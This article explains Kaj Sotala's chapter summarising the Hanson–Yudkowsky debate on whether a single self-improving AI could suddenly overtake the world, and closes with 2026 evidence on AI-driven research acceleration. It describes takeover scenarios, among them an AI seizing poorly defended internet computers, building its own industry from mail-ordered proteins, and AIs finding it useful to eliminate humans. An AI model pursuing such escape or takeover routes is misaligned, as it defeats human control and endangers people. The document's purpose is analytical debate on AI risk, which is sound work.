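# Kaj Sotala's Summary of the Hanson–Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate

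## What is the summary, and what debate does it condense?

"AI-Foom Debate Summary" is a chapter by Kaj Sotala, a researcher in Helsinki, that condenses a long argument between the economist Robin Hanson and the artificial intelligence theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. It appears on pages 505 to 561 of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), an ebook by the two men from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded. They argued about what would happen once machines became good at designing better ones. Yudkowsky thought a single AI could improve itself so fast that it would overtake the rest of the world. Hanson also expected rapid growth, but thought many firms, countries and machines would share in it, with none far ahead of the others.

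An *intelligence explosion* is a hypothetical event in which machines become better than humans at designing machines, and each generation designs a more capable successor. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. In a *foom*, or *hard takeoff*, an AI goes from limited ability to dominance too fast for others to respond. An intelligence explosion need not include a foom, because the gains could spread through the economy (a *global* explosion) instead of staying inside one project (a *local* one).

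Yudkowsky and Hanson also had different machines in mind. Yudkowsky thought mostly about hand-coded AI, which programmers write from scratch. Hanson thought that *whole-brain emulation* would probably come first, in which engineers scan a human brain and run it as software. The result is called an *em*. The debate mattered to Yudkowsky because he wanted researchers to build *Friendly AI*, his term for an AI designed to keep its values good for humanity as it grows more capable. This is most urgent if one AI may end up with all the power.

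### The debate, 2008 to 2011

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote for the same blog, Overcoming Bias. Hanson taught economics at George Mason University and had spent nine years as a computer researcher, and Yudkowsky was a research fellow at his own institute. The first post in Hanson and Yudkowsky's ebook of the debate is Hanson's, dated 12 November 2008. In it he asks readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools until it can dominate most industries, and to consider what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. By 18 November both were setting out their general positions, and the exchange continued into December. The ebook reprints it in fifty-five chapters: twenty-seven by Hanson, twenty-five by Yudkowsky, and three by guest authors, two of them by Carl Shulman and one by James Miller.

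They met again in June 2011 for a ninety-minute live debate at a private event held by the trading firm Jane Street Capital. Yudkowsky argued, and Hanson denied, that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than the first movers in the farming and industrial revolutions had. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 after it, with many more people undecided at the end. Hanson (2011), in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, gave the result little weight because he thought contrarians usually win such debates.

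MIRI announced the free book on 4 September 2013 in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate is now available as an eBook!* (2013). The book contains the posts, a transcript of the live debate, Sotala's summary, and a new technical report by Yudkowsky on the same question. Sotala's summary is the second-to-last chapter, after about 500 pages of the material it condenses.

### From commission to chapter

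By Sotala's own account, the summary predates the plan for the book. When he posted his draft, *A summary of the Hanson-Yudkowsky FOOM debate* (2012), he explained that "Luke" (Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director) had asked him in late spring of that year to write "a summary and analysis" to be published somewhere. Other work then took priority, and Sotala shared the unfinished draft because a reader had asked for it and he did not expect to finish soon. The Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, dates the draft to November 2012 in its wiki entry on the debate.

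Sotala was close to Yudkowsky's side of the debate. MIRI's *September 2012 Newsletter* (2012) introduced him as one of two new full-time research fellows and said he was working on several papers about AI risk strategy. He was also still a student, since his list of *Academic Papers* includes a 2015 master's thesis in computer science at the University of Helsinki. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) surveyed ways a digital mind might outdo a human one, and already used two terms from Yudkowsky that matter in the later chapter. *Recursive self-improvement* is the improvement of the very process that produces further improvements. *Optimization power* in the paper means an agent's general ability to achieve its goals, including its allies and resources. The chapter stays closer to Yudkowsky's usage, where the term means a process's ability to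 hit very small targets in a very large space of possibilities.

An employee of Yudkowsky's institute wrote the summary at its director's request, and the institute published it. That is a reason to check the summary against Hanson's own posts, but it isn't in itself evidence of a slant.

The draft changed before it appeared in the book. Commenters referred to numbered bullets, but the chapter is mostly continuous prose. One commenter, Tarn Somervell, advised Sotala to stress the number of solutions to a problem relative to the number of all possible states, and suggested writing this as a fraction. Sotala agreed, and the published text includes such a fraction, with all possible molecules with carbon divided by all possible molecules.

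The headings "Hanson's Singularity scenario" and "Local or global singularity?" also changed, with "intelligence explosion" replacing "singularity" in both. The new term fits Hanson's scenario only loosely. In the technical report that follows Sotala's chapter, Yudkowsky distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a general economic speed-up, which he says people now often call a "Singularity". He counts Hanson's model, in which an economy run on ems doubles its output in a matter of months, as a speed-up.

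The chapter is dated 28 January 2013, but someone worked on it after that, since several footnotes give 26 June 2013 as the access date for a web page. The chapter also uses the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which replaced Singularity Institute and which MIRI (2013) announced two days after the chapter's date. This is weak evidence of later work, because staff would have known the new name in advance.

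### Arrangement and wording

Sotala sorted the material by topic, hoping this would be easier to follow than the order of the posts. The chapter has eleven numbered sections.

| Section | First page | Matter |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Introduction | 505 | The idea of an intelligence explosion; the two disputants |
| 2. Overview | 506 | Points of agreement and the main disagreement |
| 3. The Optimization Power Argument | 508 | Yudkowsky on search, evolution and human intelligence |
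| 4. Recursive Self-Improvement | 515 | Yudkowsky on minds that can redesign themselves |
| 5. Hard Takeoff | 522 | Yudkowsky on the routes to a sudden jump |
| 6. Questioning Optimization Power | 526 | Hanson's objections, with Yudkowsky's replies |
| 7. Hanson's Intelligence Explosion Scenario | 537 | Brain emulations, and who gains from great economic transitions |
| 8. Architecture versus Content, Sharing of Information | 542 | Whether a mind owes more to its overall design or to its stock of knowledge |
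| 9. Modularity of Knowledge | 545 | Whether different AIs could trade what they learn |
| 10. Local or Global Intelligence Explosion? | 549 | Whether one group could do without the rest of the economy |
| 11. Wrap-up | 554 | Each man's view of where they still differ |

The summary covers only Yudkowsky's side for about eighteen pages, in sections 3 to 5, before Hanson's objections begin. The ebook reverses this order. Its first chapter opens with Hanson's UberTool puzzle, and Yudkowsky's theory comes partly in answer to it. In the summary, UberTool first appears on page 534, as one of several objections.

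Sorting by topic also removes the dates. In section 8, Sotala reports Hanson mentioning a "recent paper" by Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Google. Norvig wrote it in May 2011, shortly before the live debate, but the section also covers Hanson's defence of the AI project Cyc, the subject of a 2008 post. A reader of the summary alone cannot tell that the post and the paper are two and a half years apart, or whether Hanson or Yudkowsky changed his position in that time.

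An editor's note at the head of the chapter also warns that the text contains many direct quotations from earlier chapters, not all of them in quotation marks. One example is in the passage on Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who led a team in the 1960s that built computer tools to help people think and work. Hanson treats that team as a real-life UberTool. One of Sotala's sentences takes its first fourteen words and its last eight from Hanson's post "Friendly Teams" without quotation marks, and only the middle is new. Hanson wrote that the tools "did not seem" to have made the team radically productive, while Sotala writes that the team was not radically more productive. The difference is small, but because a phrase in the chapter may be Hanson's, Yudkowsky's or Sotala's, anyone who wants to quote Hanson or Yudkowsky needs the original post.

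### The missing analysis

Muehlhauser had asked for an analysis as well as a summary, but the published chapter contains very little analysis. The contents list of the unfinished draft, *A summary of the Hanson-Yudkowsky FOOM debate*, has a "Conclusions" section after the "Wrap-up", but Sotala may never have written it. The published chapter has no such section. Its introduction describes it only as "a summary of their debate", and its last paragraph ends with another disagreement between the two men.

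Two short notes labeled "Analysis" remain in the summary. The first, on page 511, reads like Sotala's reminder to himself: "It feels like this should be made more rigorous, or otherwise explained better." It concerns Yudkowsky's claim that evolution is a *cumulative* search, in which each success affects what comes next, while star formation is not. Sotala objects that stars also form gradually from what was there before, and that this could be called cumulative too.

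Yudkowsky had already resolved much of this difficulty in the post behind the passage, "The First World Takeover". He granted there that stars make planets more likely, and planets make tidal pools more likely. But he argued that a replicator is different because it tries out variations close to a pattern that already works, keeps the better ones and searches again from there. Sotala describes that process on the next page without connecting it to his doubt about stars.

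The second note, on page 551, appears in the discussion of whether a self-sufficient group could pull away from the world economy. Sotala notes that the engineer John Storrs Hall had made essentially the same argument in a 2008 paper. Hall argued that AIs would at first gain from trading with everyone, but that very fast AIs would eventually do better by trading only among themselves.

Sotala then draws a comparison with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a group owes a fraction *f* of its performance to one capability and makes that capability *n* times better, its overall performance improves by a factor of 1 / [(1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*]. When *f* is one half, a tenfold improvement yields a factor of about 1.8, and even the largest improvement cannot yield more than 2. When *f* is 0.95, the same tenfold improvement yields about 6.9, and the ceiling is 20. A group that depends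 on outsiders for half of its productivity therefore gains little from its own inventions, while a nearly self-sufficient group can gain a great deal. Sotala stated the law in almost the same words in his 2012 paper, which suggests that the comparison is his own, although he does not distinguish it from the disputants' views in the chapter.

### The main disagreement

Sotala opens his overview with what Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on. Both thought that machine intelligence would have an almost unprecedented impact, that it would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that some people should be working on how to make it friendly. They differed modestly on whether emulations or hand-coded AI would come first.

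According to Sotala's overview, Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about how likely a single hand-coded AI is to go, suddenly and without warning, "from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful". He gives Hanson's estimate as less than 1% and Yudkowsky's as more than 10%. Both figures come from Hanson's post "Setting the Stage".

The two estimates differ by at least a factor of ten, but they are only bounds. Someone who thought the event rather unlikely could say "more than 10%", and so could someone who was almost sure of it. The event is also defined narrowly, as one hand-coded AI rising without warning from almost nothing. Hanson's estimate would not be wrong if ems doubled the world economy every few months, or if a large population of AIs together surpassed humanity, however badly things went for people.

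Sotala traces the disagreement to the kind of reasoning each man trusted. Yudkowsky argued from optimization power and its growth over the history of life. Hanson preferred the models economists use to study innovation and growth, because researchers had already tried them on many cases. This difference led to the narrower disputes Sotala lists at the end of the overview: how local an AI's resources would be, how much different AIs would share with each other, and whether the winner would take everything.

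## How does it present Yudkowsky's case for a sudden takeoff?

Sotala's summary bases Yudkowsky's case for a sudden takeoff on two claims. The first is that the quality of a search for good designs matters far more than the resources it uses. The second is that an AI able to improve its own way of searching would start a feedback loop that neither evolution nor human science has had.

### Search and optimization power

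Sotala begins with the *search space*, a computer science term for the collection of all candidate solutions to a problem, with similar candidates close together. Among car designs, a fifty-ton truck is close to a forty-nine-ton truck and far from a sports car. Someone who joins atoms at random will soon make a molecule with carbon in it, but would probably not make a living cat in the lifetime of the universe. Finding the cat takes a guided search, such as one that keeps moving closer to the goal.

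Yudkowsky calls anything that hits such tiny targets an optimization process. Human engineers qualify, and so does evolution, which began with the first molecule that copied itself. In Sotala's invented example, the chance of coming across such a molecule is 10⁻³⁰ at first and rises to 10⁻²⁰ once it has made ten billion copies. Copying errors then start evolution's cumulative search.

The speed of an optimization process depends on three things. Its *resources* are things like computing power or the number of organisms in a population. Its *efficiency* is the amount of search it gets from those resources, which depends on how the optimizer works. The *slope* is how readily small changes lead to something better. For example, evolution can follow a chain of six mutations more easily than a chain of three if each of the six brings a large advantage.

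In Sotala's summary, Yudkowsky's case rests mainly on efficiency. Humans are a tiny share of the planet's biomass, but a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, while natural selection needs millions of years to produce a complex new design. A small, efficient optimizer can therefore outdo a huge, inefficient one. But Sotala gives no unit for optimization power, so readers cannot work out how efficient an AI would have to be to make up for everyone else's resources.

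Yudkowsky also uses human evolution to argue that better minds do not become ever harder to find. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. If selection pressure stayed about the same throughout, he reasons, returns cannot have been diminishing, at least up to the human level. Hanson questions that assumption because evolution may have become more efficient as it built up a library of reusable parts. Each step could then have been harder than the last even though progress was steady.

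### What recursion adds

Sotala then describes four ways one improvement can lead to others. In a *cascade*, one development opens the way to the next, as happened somewhere between the ancestors of chimpanzees and humans. A *cycle* is a repeating cascade in which A improves B, which improves A again. An *insight* is knowledge that makes a whole class of problems easier, as algebra did. In *recursion*, the optimizer improves itself.

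To show why recursion would be new, Yudkowsky divides the work of a mind into five levels.

| Level | What it contains | In a human |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive | The process that builds the mind | Natural selection |
| Cognitive | The mind's basic algorithms | Neural circuitry, which its owner cannot inspect |
| Metaknowledge | Knowledge of how to discover things | The scientific method |
| Knowledge | Facts about the world | How gravity works |
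| Object | Particular problems | Building a bridge |

In humans, influence runs from the top level of the table to the bottom. Natural selection shaped the brain, brains invented science, science produced knowledge, and engineers use that knowledge to build bridges, but the bridges don't improve the engineers' neural circuitry. An AI's metacognitive level is at first its programmers. If they ask the AI for a better algorithm for storing memories than the one it uses, it can find one and install it in its own code, so the bottom level now influences the top one.

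Sotala expresses the change as a move from *y* = *f*(*t*), where output depends only on how much time has passed, to *dy*/*dt* = *f*(*y*), where the rate of growth depends on the level already reached. He gives the example of a bond that pays 5% interest. Starting with 1 unit, an owner who sets the interest aside has 3.5 units after 50 years, while one who continuously reinvests it has *e*^2.5, or about 12.2.

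But whether reinvestment produces an explosion depends on the shape of *f*. Other choices of *f* give different results with the same starting amount and the same 5%.

| Rule for growth | Amount after 50 years |
|---|---|
| Interest set aside | 3.5 |
| *dy*/*dt* = 0.05/*y* | 2.4 |
| *dy*/*dt* = 0.05√*y* | 5.1 |
| *dy*/*dt* = 0.05*y* | 12.2 |
| *dy*/*dt* = 0.05*y*² | Infinite after 20 years |

In the second row, growth feeds on itself but is still slower than plain interest, because each gain makes the next one harder. The fourth row, Sotala's own example, is ordinary exponential growth, which economies already have. Yudkowsky's case needs growth closer to the last row, or an exponential with a very short doubling time. He did not think anyone could solve such an equation for a real AI. He used it only to argue that past trends are a poor guide to a future with a new feedback loop.

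### Flatline or blow up

Sotala gives two examples of self-improvement that stopped. An optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can make itself slightly faster once, but then it has made every improvement it can. EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, went further. It solved problems with rules of thumb, some of which could change other rules, including the ones that did the changing. It started with the rule "investigate extreme cases" and moved on to cases close to the extremes, but eventually it stopped finding useful changes. Yudkowsky argues that EURISKO stalled because it never had human-level intelligence to apply to its own design.

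Yudkowsky concludes that a self-improving AI should "either flatline or blow up". Gradual progress that humans could watch and keep up with would require just the right rate of diminishing returns. He compares the AI to a pile of uranium, in which *k* is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. In the technical report that follows Sotala's chapter, Yudkowsky gives the figures for the first reactor, started in Chicago in 1942. With *k* at 1.0006, its neutron level doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because a few of the neutrons appear after a delay. Without the delay, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same *k*.

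The comparison shows that a small difference in conditions can produce a huge difference in speed. But it also leaves more room between flatlining and blowing up than the slogan suggests. If each gain leads to another 0.9 times as large, the gains eventually add up to ten times the first, and at 0.99 they add up to a hundred times. An AI that improved this way would flatline, but possibly at a level that changed the world. Both of the self-improving programs in the chapter flatlined, so the case for a blow-up rests on the theory and on the rise of humans, which was not recursive in Yudkowsky's sense.

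### Routes to a hard takeoff

Yudkowsky did not think a hard takeoff needed explosive self-improvement, because a few final changes to an AI's design might be enough. As evidence, he noted that human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts, and that the human brain is only about three times as large as one would expect in a primate of human size. He admitted that this evidence is only suggestive.

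An AI that improves itself slowly might also jump ahead by moving to a system ten thousand times as powerful, or by taking over badly defended computers on the internet. Every later improvement would then make use of that extra power. Speed is also part of the case, since a processor of the time ran two billion cycles a second while a neuron fires about a hundred times a second, although a single processor cycle accomplishes very little. Yudkowsky expected another jump once an AI understood its own workings well enough to rewrite a major AI textbook.

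Yudkowsky allowed for three ways AI might develop. In the first, researchers who only partly understand minds build an AI that finds its own improvements, reaches the level of a very smart human and keeps improving rapidly. In the second, which he thought less likely, researchers improve an AI fairly smoothly, perhaps up to average human ability, because it cannot yet improve itself. In the third, researchers with deep insight build an AI that can prove its changes to itself are safe, which he considered the only plausible path to Friendly AI. His analysis ruled out an AI that improves itself up to the level of a very smart human and then stops. It also seemed to rule out one that its programmers take smoothly past human level without it ever understanding itself.

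### UberTool and the arithmetic of bottlenecks

Hanson challenges all of this with his UberTool puzzle. He asks why anyone should believe such a plan of an AI if nobody would believe it of a company. His real-life example is Engelbart's team, which in 1968 showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext, years ahead of everyone else. By the early 1970s the team had lost most of its funding, and its members dispersed. Hanson's explanation is that tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

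Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's project was "insufficiently recursive". Copying and pasting saves a writer some typing, but most of the work is thinking of good sentences and arguments, and Engelbart could not improve the parts of the brain that do that thinking. If a tool supplies 5% of a team's performance, making the tool 50% better improves the team by 2.5%. If it supplies half, the team gains 25%, which is much more likely to lead to the next improvement. Even a 50% boost that leads to another 10% and then 1% leaves a team only 1.67 times as productive as before, which is not enough to beat an outside world with a thousand times as many brains.

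This arithmetic treats the parts of a job as separate amounts that add up, whereas Amdahl's law, which Sotala brings in later, treats them as steps that must all be completed. The two methods roughly agree for small gains. Where Yudkowsky gets 25%, Amdahl's law gives 20%. But they differ enormously for large ones. If a group makes the part that supplies half its performance a thousand times better, the additive method makes the group about 500 times as productive, while Amdahl's law makes it only about twice as productive. Even if that part supplied nine-tenths of the group's performance, Amdahl's law would give a factor of only about 9.9. Sotala does not point out this difference, but much of the argument depends on it, because it decides whether the steps a brilliant AI cannot speed up still limit its overall progress.

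The Swedish statistician Olle Häggström raised this problem soon after the book came out, in *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate* (2013). He supposed that writing takes up 2% of research time and the thinking inside an AI takes up 90%. Better word processors soon stop helping, because they can never save more than the 2%. He asked whether the gains from speeding up the other 90% would also run out, once logistics and other outside work became the bottleneck. If the AI's part became a thousand times faster, it would take up less than 1% of the remaining time, and the work outside the AI, originally 10%, would take up the rest.

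Häggström's suggested answer is that a better AI could improve the logistics as well. He then asked why the same would not be true of word processors, and was not sure that Yudkowsky had settled the matter. Part of the answer is that a general intelligence might be able to redesign a laboratory, which a word processor cannot do, so the AI's share of the work could grow as it improved. How fast it could grow depends on practical matters such as experiments, factories and suppliers, and cannot be worked out from the theory of recursion.

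### A week or a century

Near the end of the chapter, Sotala reports Yudkowsky's argument that a takeoff would probably last less than a week or more than a century. A two-gigahertz processor performs about 10¹⁵ operations in a row in a week and about 10¹⁹ in a century. Yudkowsky saw no reason why the number needed for superintelligence should fall within that narrow range. If it lies above the range, he added, any faster AI will overtake the slow one. He called this an "antiprediction", meaning a claim that sounds startling but follows from giving no special weight to the timescales humans are used to. He compared it to telling someone that a lottery ticket will probably lose.

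The argument assumes that every order of magnitude is equally likely, and even then the answer depends on where the range begins and ends. The gap from a week to a century covers about 14% of the orders of magnitude between a single processor operation and the age of the universe, but more than half of those between an hour and a thousand years. Lottery odds are known because the designers made every combination equally likely, but nobody has done the same for AI research. A sceptic may well think that the time people need to run experiments and build chips is evidence of how long a takeoff would last. Counting processor operations also leaves out any step outside the processor.

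### The loop in 2026

Companies now measure part of the loop Yudkowsky described. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports on how coding agents, AI systems that write and run code on their own, speed up the company's research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). OpenAI still described humans as central to AI development.

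Amdahl's law gives a reason to worry about that unevenness. If agents did 46% of all research instantly and people did the rest at the old pace, research would go less than twice as fast. This is only an illustration, because success on one class of tasks is not the same as a share of all research.

Evidence about the models themselves is more striking and harder to interpret. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the *pretraining loss* of 13 OpenAI models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

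One would expect a sharp bend like this if AI had begun to speed up its own development, but it has other possible causes. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argued that OpenAI had neglected larger pretraining runs for two years, then applied two years of ordinary human research and spare computing power all at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that the test data were small. He also passed on a concern, which he doubted, that the curve's shape is an artifact of measurement.

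Kaplan (2026) pointed out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss also leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) gave an example in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. The writer nostalgebraist used such an index in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, and found that progress had roughly doubled in speed once at OpenAI, in 2024, and once at Anthropic, in late 2025. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain the first speedup, so both may have come from training models to reason at length.

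METR also had unusual access to Anthropic's internal evidence, but outsiders can check little of what it saw. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, and that much of it could be read in several ways. The Decoder reported on a smaller public test, a contest to speed up the training of a model, in which GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved real improvements of only about 1% and 1.5%, while the older GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 achieved none. Stronger models have since replaced all four.

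These findings fit Yudkowsky's idea that work at the object level can feed back into the process that builds minds. They fit much less well with his view that progress either flatlines or blows up, since people have so far been able to follow the models' progress from one release to the next, though that could still be the early part of a steeper curve. The loop also looks different from the chapter's example of an AI rewriting its own code. In 2026 the metacognitive level is a large company whose staff and agents together train the next model on vast numbers of chips. In his reply about Engelbart, Yudkowsky says a group that depends on others for much of its progress is unlikely to pull far ahead of the world, and these companies still depend on outside suppliers for chips and electricity.

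## How does it present Hanson's case for growth spread across many actors?

Hanson expected AI to improve through many innovations spread among people and firms that depend on one another, because economies have grown that way before. Sotala's account of Hanson's side in Hanson and Yudkowsky's ebook begins with a discussion of method.

### Tested models and unprecedented events

An *abstraction* is a model that leaves out some details to bring out others. Hanson wanted *vetted* abstractions, ones that a research community has already tested and found useful. He argued that new theories are easy to invent, so people should try them where they know a lot before applying them where they know little. For example, a theory of how Einstein made his discoveries should also work for ordinary insights, because there are too few Einsteins to test it on.

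By this standard, recursion is not new. A larger population has more inventors, and cheaper transport lets factories serve larger markets. Growth economics already includes many such loops, and none of them has let one party take over the world.

Yudkowsky replied that economists had tested these models only on human beings and had treated the brain as a black box that nobody opens or improves. In the model from one influential growth paper, people produce new ideas by combining old ones. If they combine three at a time, *N* ideas give *N*!/(3!(*N* − 3)!) possibilities, which is 120 for ten ideas and 161,700 for a hundred. Yudkowsky thought the formula had little evidence behind it and dealt with thinking only superficially. He asked whether the last fifty years would have gone the same way if the researchers had run on the latest computer chips.

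Hanson answered that every model has unrealistic parts, and that the standard mind in economics is an ideal maximiser of expected utility rather than a specifically human one. He did not object to analysing changed brains, as long as the analysis used tested tools. His own paper on machine intelligence treats labour as a single quantity that combines the number of workers with their hours, training and speed of thought. Yudkowsky objected that speed and numbers have different effects. Software managers know that a hundred times as many programmers cannot do what the same programmers could do in a hundred times as long.

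Yudkowsky's objection is reasonable, because a model's success with human populations does not show that it will work for much faster minds. He also noted that Hanson's paper applied growth theory to an economy nobody had observed, just as his own model of faster chip designers did. This makes the two models equally untested, so it is no reason to prefer Yudkowsky's.

Yudkowsky thought the right method depends on the subject. Engineers can calculate a moon rocket's path before the first launch because they know the physics. In messier subjects, people often do best with the *outside view*, which means expecting an event to go like earlier ones of its kind. For an event with no real precedent, such as the creation of AI, he recommended a *weak inside view*, which means thinking through the causes and drawing only "loose, qualitative conclusions". He therefore predicted that AI would become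 powerful very quickly in human terms, but said he could not say exactly how fast. This is hard to reconcile with his argument that a takeoff would last less than a week or more than a century.

### Humans, farming and industry

Hanson wanted Yudkowsky to test his own theory on the past. As Hanson understood it, the theory ranks new optimizers, such as brains, above aids to an existing optimizer, such as sex or writing, and both above individual inventions. Hanson found little support for this ranking in the fossil record. Of its five biggest events, from the first cells to the first animals, he thought perhaps two were aids to evolution and none was a new optimizer.

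Hanson considered the more recent evidence clearer. He argued that humans, farming and industry each raised the growth rate by a similar factor, whereas Yudkowsky's theory seems to predict that the arrival of humans should stand out. He also doubted that writing led to farming or that scientific thinking led to industry, because few early farmers could write and scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without much effect. He thought farming came from slowly accumulated skill with plants and animals, and guessed that industry came from networks of specialists, which needed a large, dense economy.

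Yudkowsky answered that growth rates measure the wrong thing, because a population can shrink even as evolution finds a better design. Suppose a new kind of wolf hunts 20% better but uses 10% more energy. It will replace the old kind, but the same amount of meat will feed about 9% fewer wolves.

The example explains why an improvement might not appear in the historical record. But it also leaves Yudkowsky without a measurement that could have counted against his theory, and Hanson saw little reason to believe a theory unconnected to that record. Yudkowsky replied that rough predictions need less evidence than exact ones. His reply is a fair defence of the claim that AI progress will not look smooth, but a much weaker defence of the claim that a single AI will overtake the world.

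Hanson drew a different lesson from these transitions, which is that first movers have gained less each time.

| Transition | What the first movers gained, according to Hanson |
|---|---|
| Multicellular life | A probably tiny lineage came to dominate life's use of energy |
| Human brains | At most a few thousand individuals became the ancestors of everyone alive |
| Farming | Invading farmers made up about 20–50% of the later population in Europe, Africa and Bali |
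| Industry | Western Europeans increased their share of descendants by a factor of less than 2.5 |

The last figure is slightly off. Western Europe had about 18% of the world's people in 1500, and Hanson thought at most half of people today descend from them, which allows a factor of up to 2.8. A larger problem is that descendants are a poor measure of power. Hanson noted that Western Europe gained more in economic output than in descendants, and a country can rule a large population without replacing it.

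Hanson gave three reasons for the trend. The population now doubles in fewer generations, so a lead lasting a fixed number of doublings gives the leaders fewer generations to displace others. People have also become better at sharing information, so a new idea can spread without its inventors replacing everyone else. And economies have become more interdependent. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe, because the whole region advanced together. He admitted that the first reason depends on generation times. Software that can copy itself in minutes could reverse it.

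### Emulations and the one-year lead

Hanson expected the next transition to start with brain emulation. Once a project had made a sane and cooperative emulation, or "em", investors would pour money into the race, even if that em was very expensive. He could not imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, so he doubted the leader could be much more than a year ahead. The leader would start selling ems once they cost much less than the workers they could replace, and regulators and customers would take months or years to adjust. The leader might earn trillions, and a leading country might even dominate the world as much as Britain once did, but he thought nobody would take over the world.

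Whether a year is a short lead depends on how fast the leader is progressing. Yudkowsky considered *molecular nanotechnology*, a hypothetical way of building things atom by atom. It might let one site make everything it needs, including more machines. On computers built this way, the first useful ems might think a thousand times as fast as people, so a one-day lead would be worth nearly three years of thought. The chapter also equates an hour of the ems' time with a year of research, but at that speed an hour would be worth only about six weeks.

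Hanson replied that there is no law of increasingly local production. Large plants are often cheaper because output grows roughly with a plant's volume, while costs grow with its surface. Doubling a plant's dimensions therefore gives about eight times the output for four times the cost. Smaller local plants save on transport and can offer more variety, so either can have the advantage. Yudkowsky had imagined an AI ordering a few proteins by mail and using them to build an industry more powerful than the rest of the world's. Hanson thought this assumed an extreme degree of intelligence.

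Yudkowsky argued that even without a single winner, AIs as a group might outpace humans and find it useful to eliminate them. Hanson answered that AIs would need institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and could not easily exterminate humans without damaging those institutions. Yudkowsky thought much human cooperation depends on honour and shared morality, which AIs might lack.

### Architecture and content

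The two men also disagreed about what makes a mind capable. Hanson distinguishes a mind's *architecture*, its most important and least modular features, from its *content*, the many small modular pieces such as items of knowledge. Building an AI is largely a matter of gathering knowledge if content matters most, and many groups can do that gradually. But if architecture matters most, one team might find the right design and get far ahead of everyone else.

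Hanson's example was Cyc, a project in which Douglas Lenat's team entered everyday knowledge into a database by hand. Lenat had concluded from his earlier program, EURISKO, that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. Yudkowsky pointed out that Cyc worked less well than EURISKO, and Hanson answered that Cyc might not know enough yet.

Hanson also compared a mind to New York. The city's roads, pipes and subways have many flaws, but if someone built a better-designed city elsewhere, few people would move there. Yudkowsky thought a mind was more like a car, a single machine that takes inputs and produces outputs.

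Yudkowsky's main evidence was again the gap between humans and chimpanzees. He called intelligence a "one-wrong-number function", saying that dialing 90% of his phone number correctly does not reach someone who is 90% Eliezer Yudkowsky. Hanson suggested that a lack of social instincts might hold chimps back. He added that one important change between chimps and humans does not show that further changes could make a mind billions of times faster.

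The phone number analogy illustrates a sudden jump in ability well, but it also implies that the jump is harder to reach. If a nearly correct design is useless, a searcher cannot tell when it is getting closer. Yudkowsky's own theory of search relies on gradual improvements that the searcher can follow, and in this case there are none.

Yudkowsky also replied that even if content matters a great deal, there may be better ways of acquiring it, just as the scientific method improved on earlier ways. Hanson cited research on innovation, which finds that most progress comes from many small gains. Yudkowsky answered that a single AI might still match a whole community. A human brain is about four times as large as a chimp's, but four chimps cannot do what one human can. By the same reasoning, one large, unified mind might outdo six billion people who can only talk to each other.

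### Could AIs trade what they learn?

If AIs can exchange what they learn, a community of them should improve faster than one working alone. Yudkowsky thought this exchange would be very hard. If two AIs see an apple for the first time and each forms its own concepts about it, their thoughts are in effect written in different languages, even if both started with the same code. AIs with different architectures would find it easier to relearn everything themselves. Improvements to an AI's own code would stay local for the same reason.

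Hanson expected standards to solve much of this problem. The first car makers built whatever they liked, but cars, suppliers, filling stations and repair shops gradually came to fit together. A programming language with many users also improves faster than one with few. An AI working alone would need a huge advantage to make up for all the improvements it could not borrow.

### Twenty insights

Hanson concluded that the dispute might depend on how powerful architecture is and how many architectural insights a project could find in a given time. He imagined twenty deep insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness and making it just able to find the next. Together they would make the system 2²⁰, or about a million, times as effective, which he thought was still not enough for one AI to take over the world. In his experience, AI researchers mostly recycled a few architectural ideas, and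 he asked what evidence there was for a dense series of powerful new ones.

Whether a millionfold increase is enough depends on the AI's starting ability, which the chapter does not specify. If the AI started out equal to one person, and people's abilities simply added up, it would need about 33 doublings to match six billion people. Yudkowsky did not think abilities add up that way, so he could accept a much smaller number. Timing also matters, because rivals could copy each insight before the next arrived if the insights came a year apart, but not if all twenty came in a week.

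### Whose predictions were better?

Readers have since revisited the debate and asked whose view better predicted what happened. They disagree about the overall result, but several of the predictions are now fairly easy to judge.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
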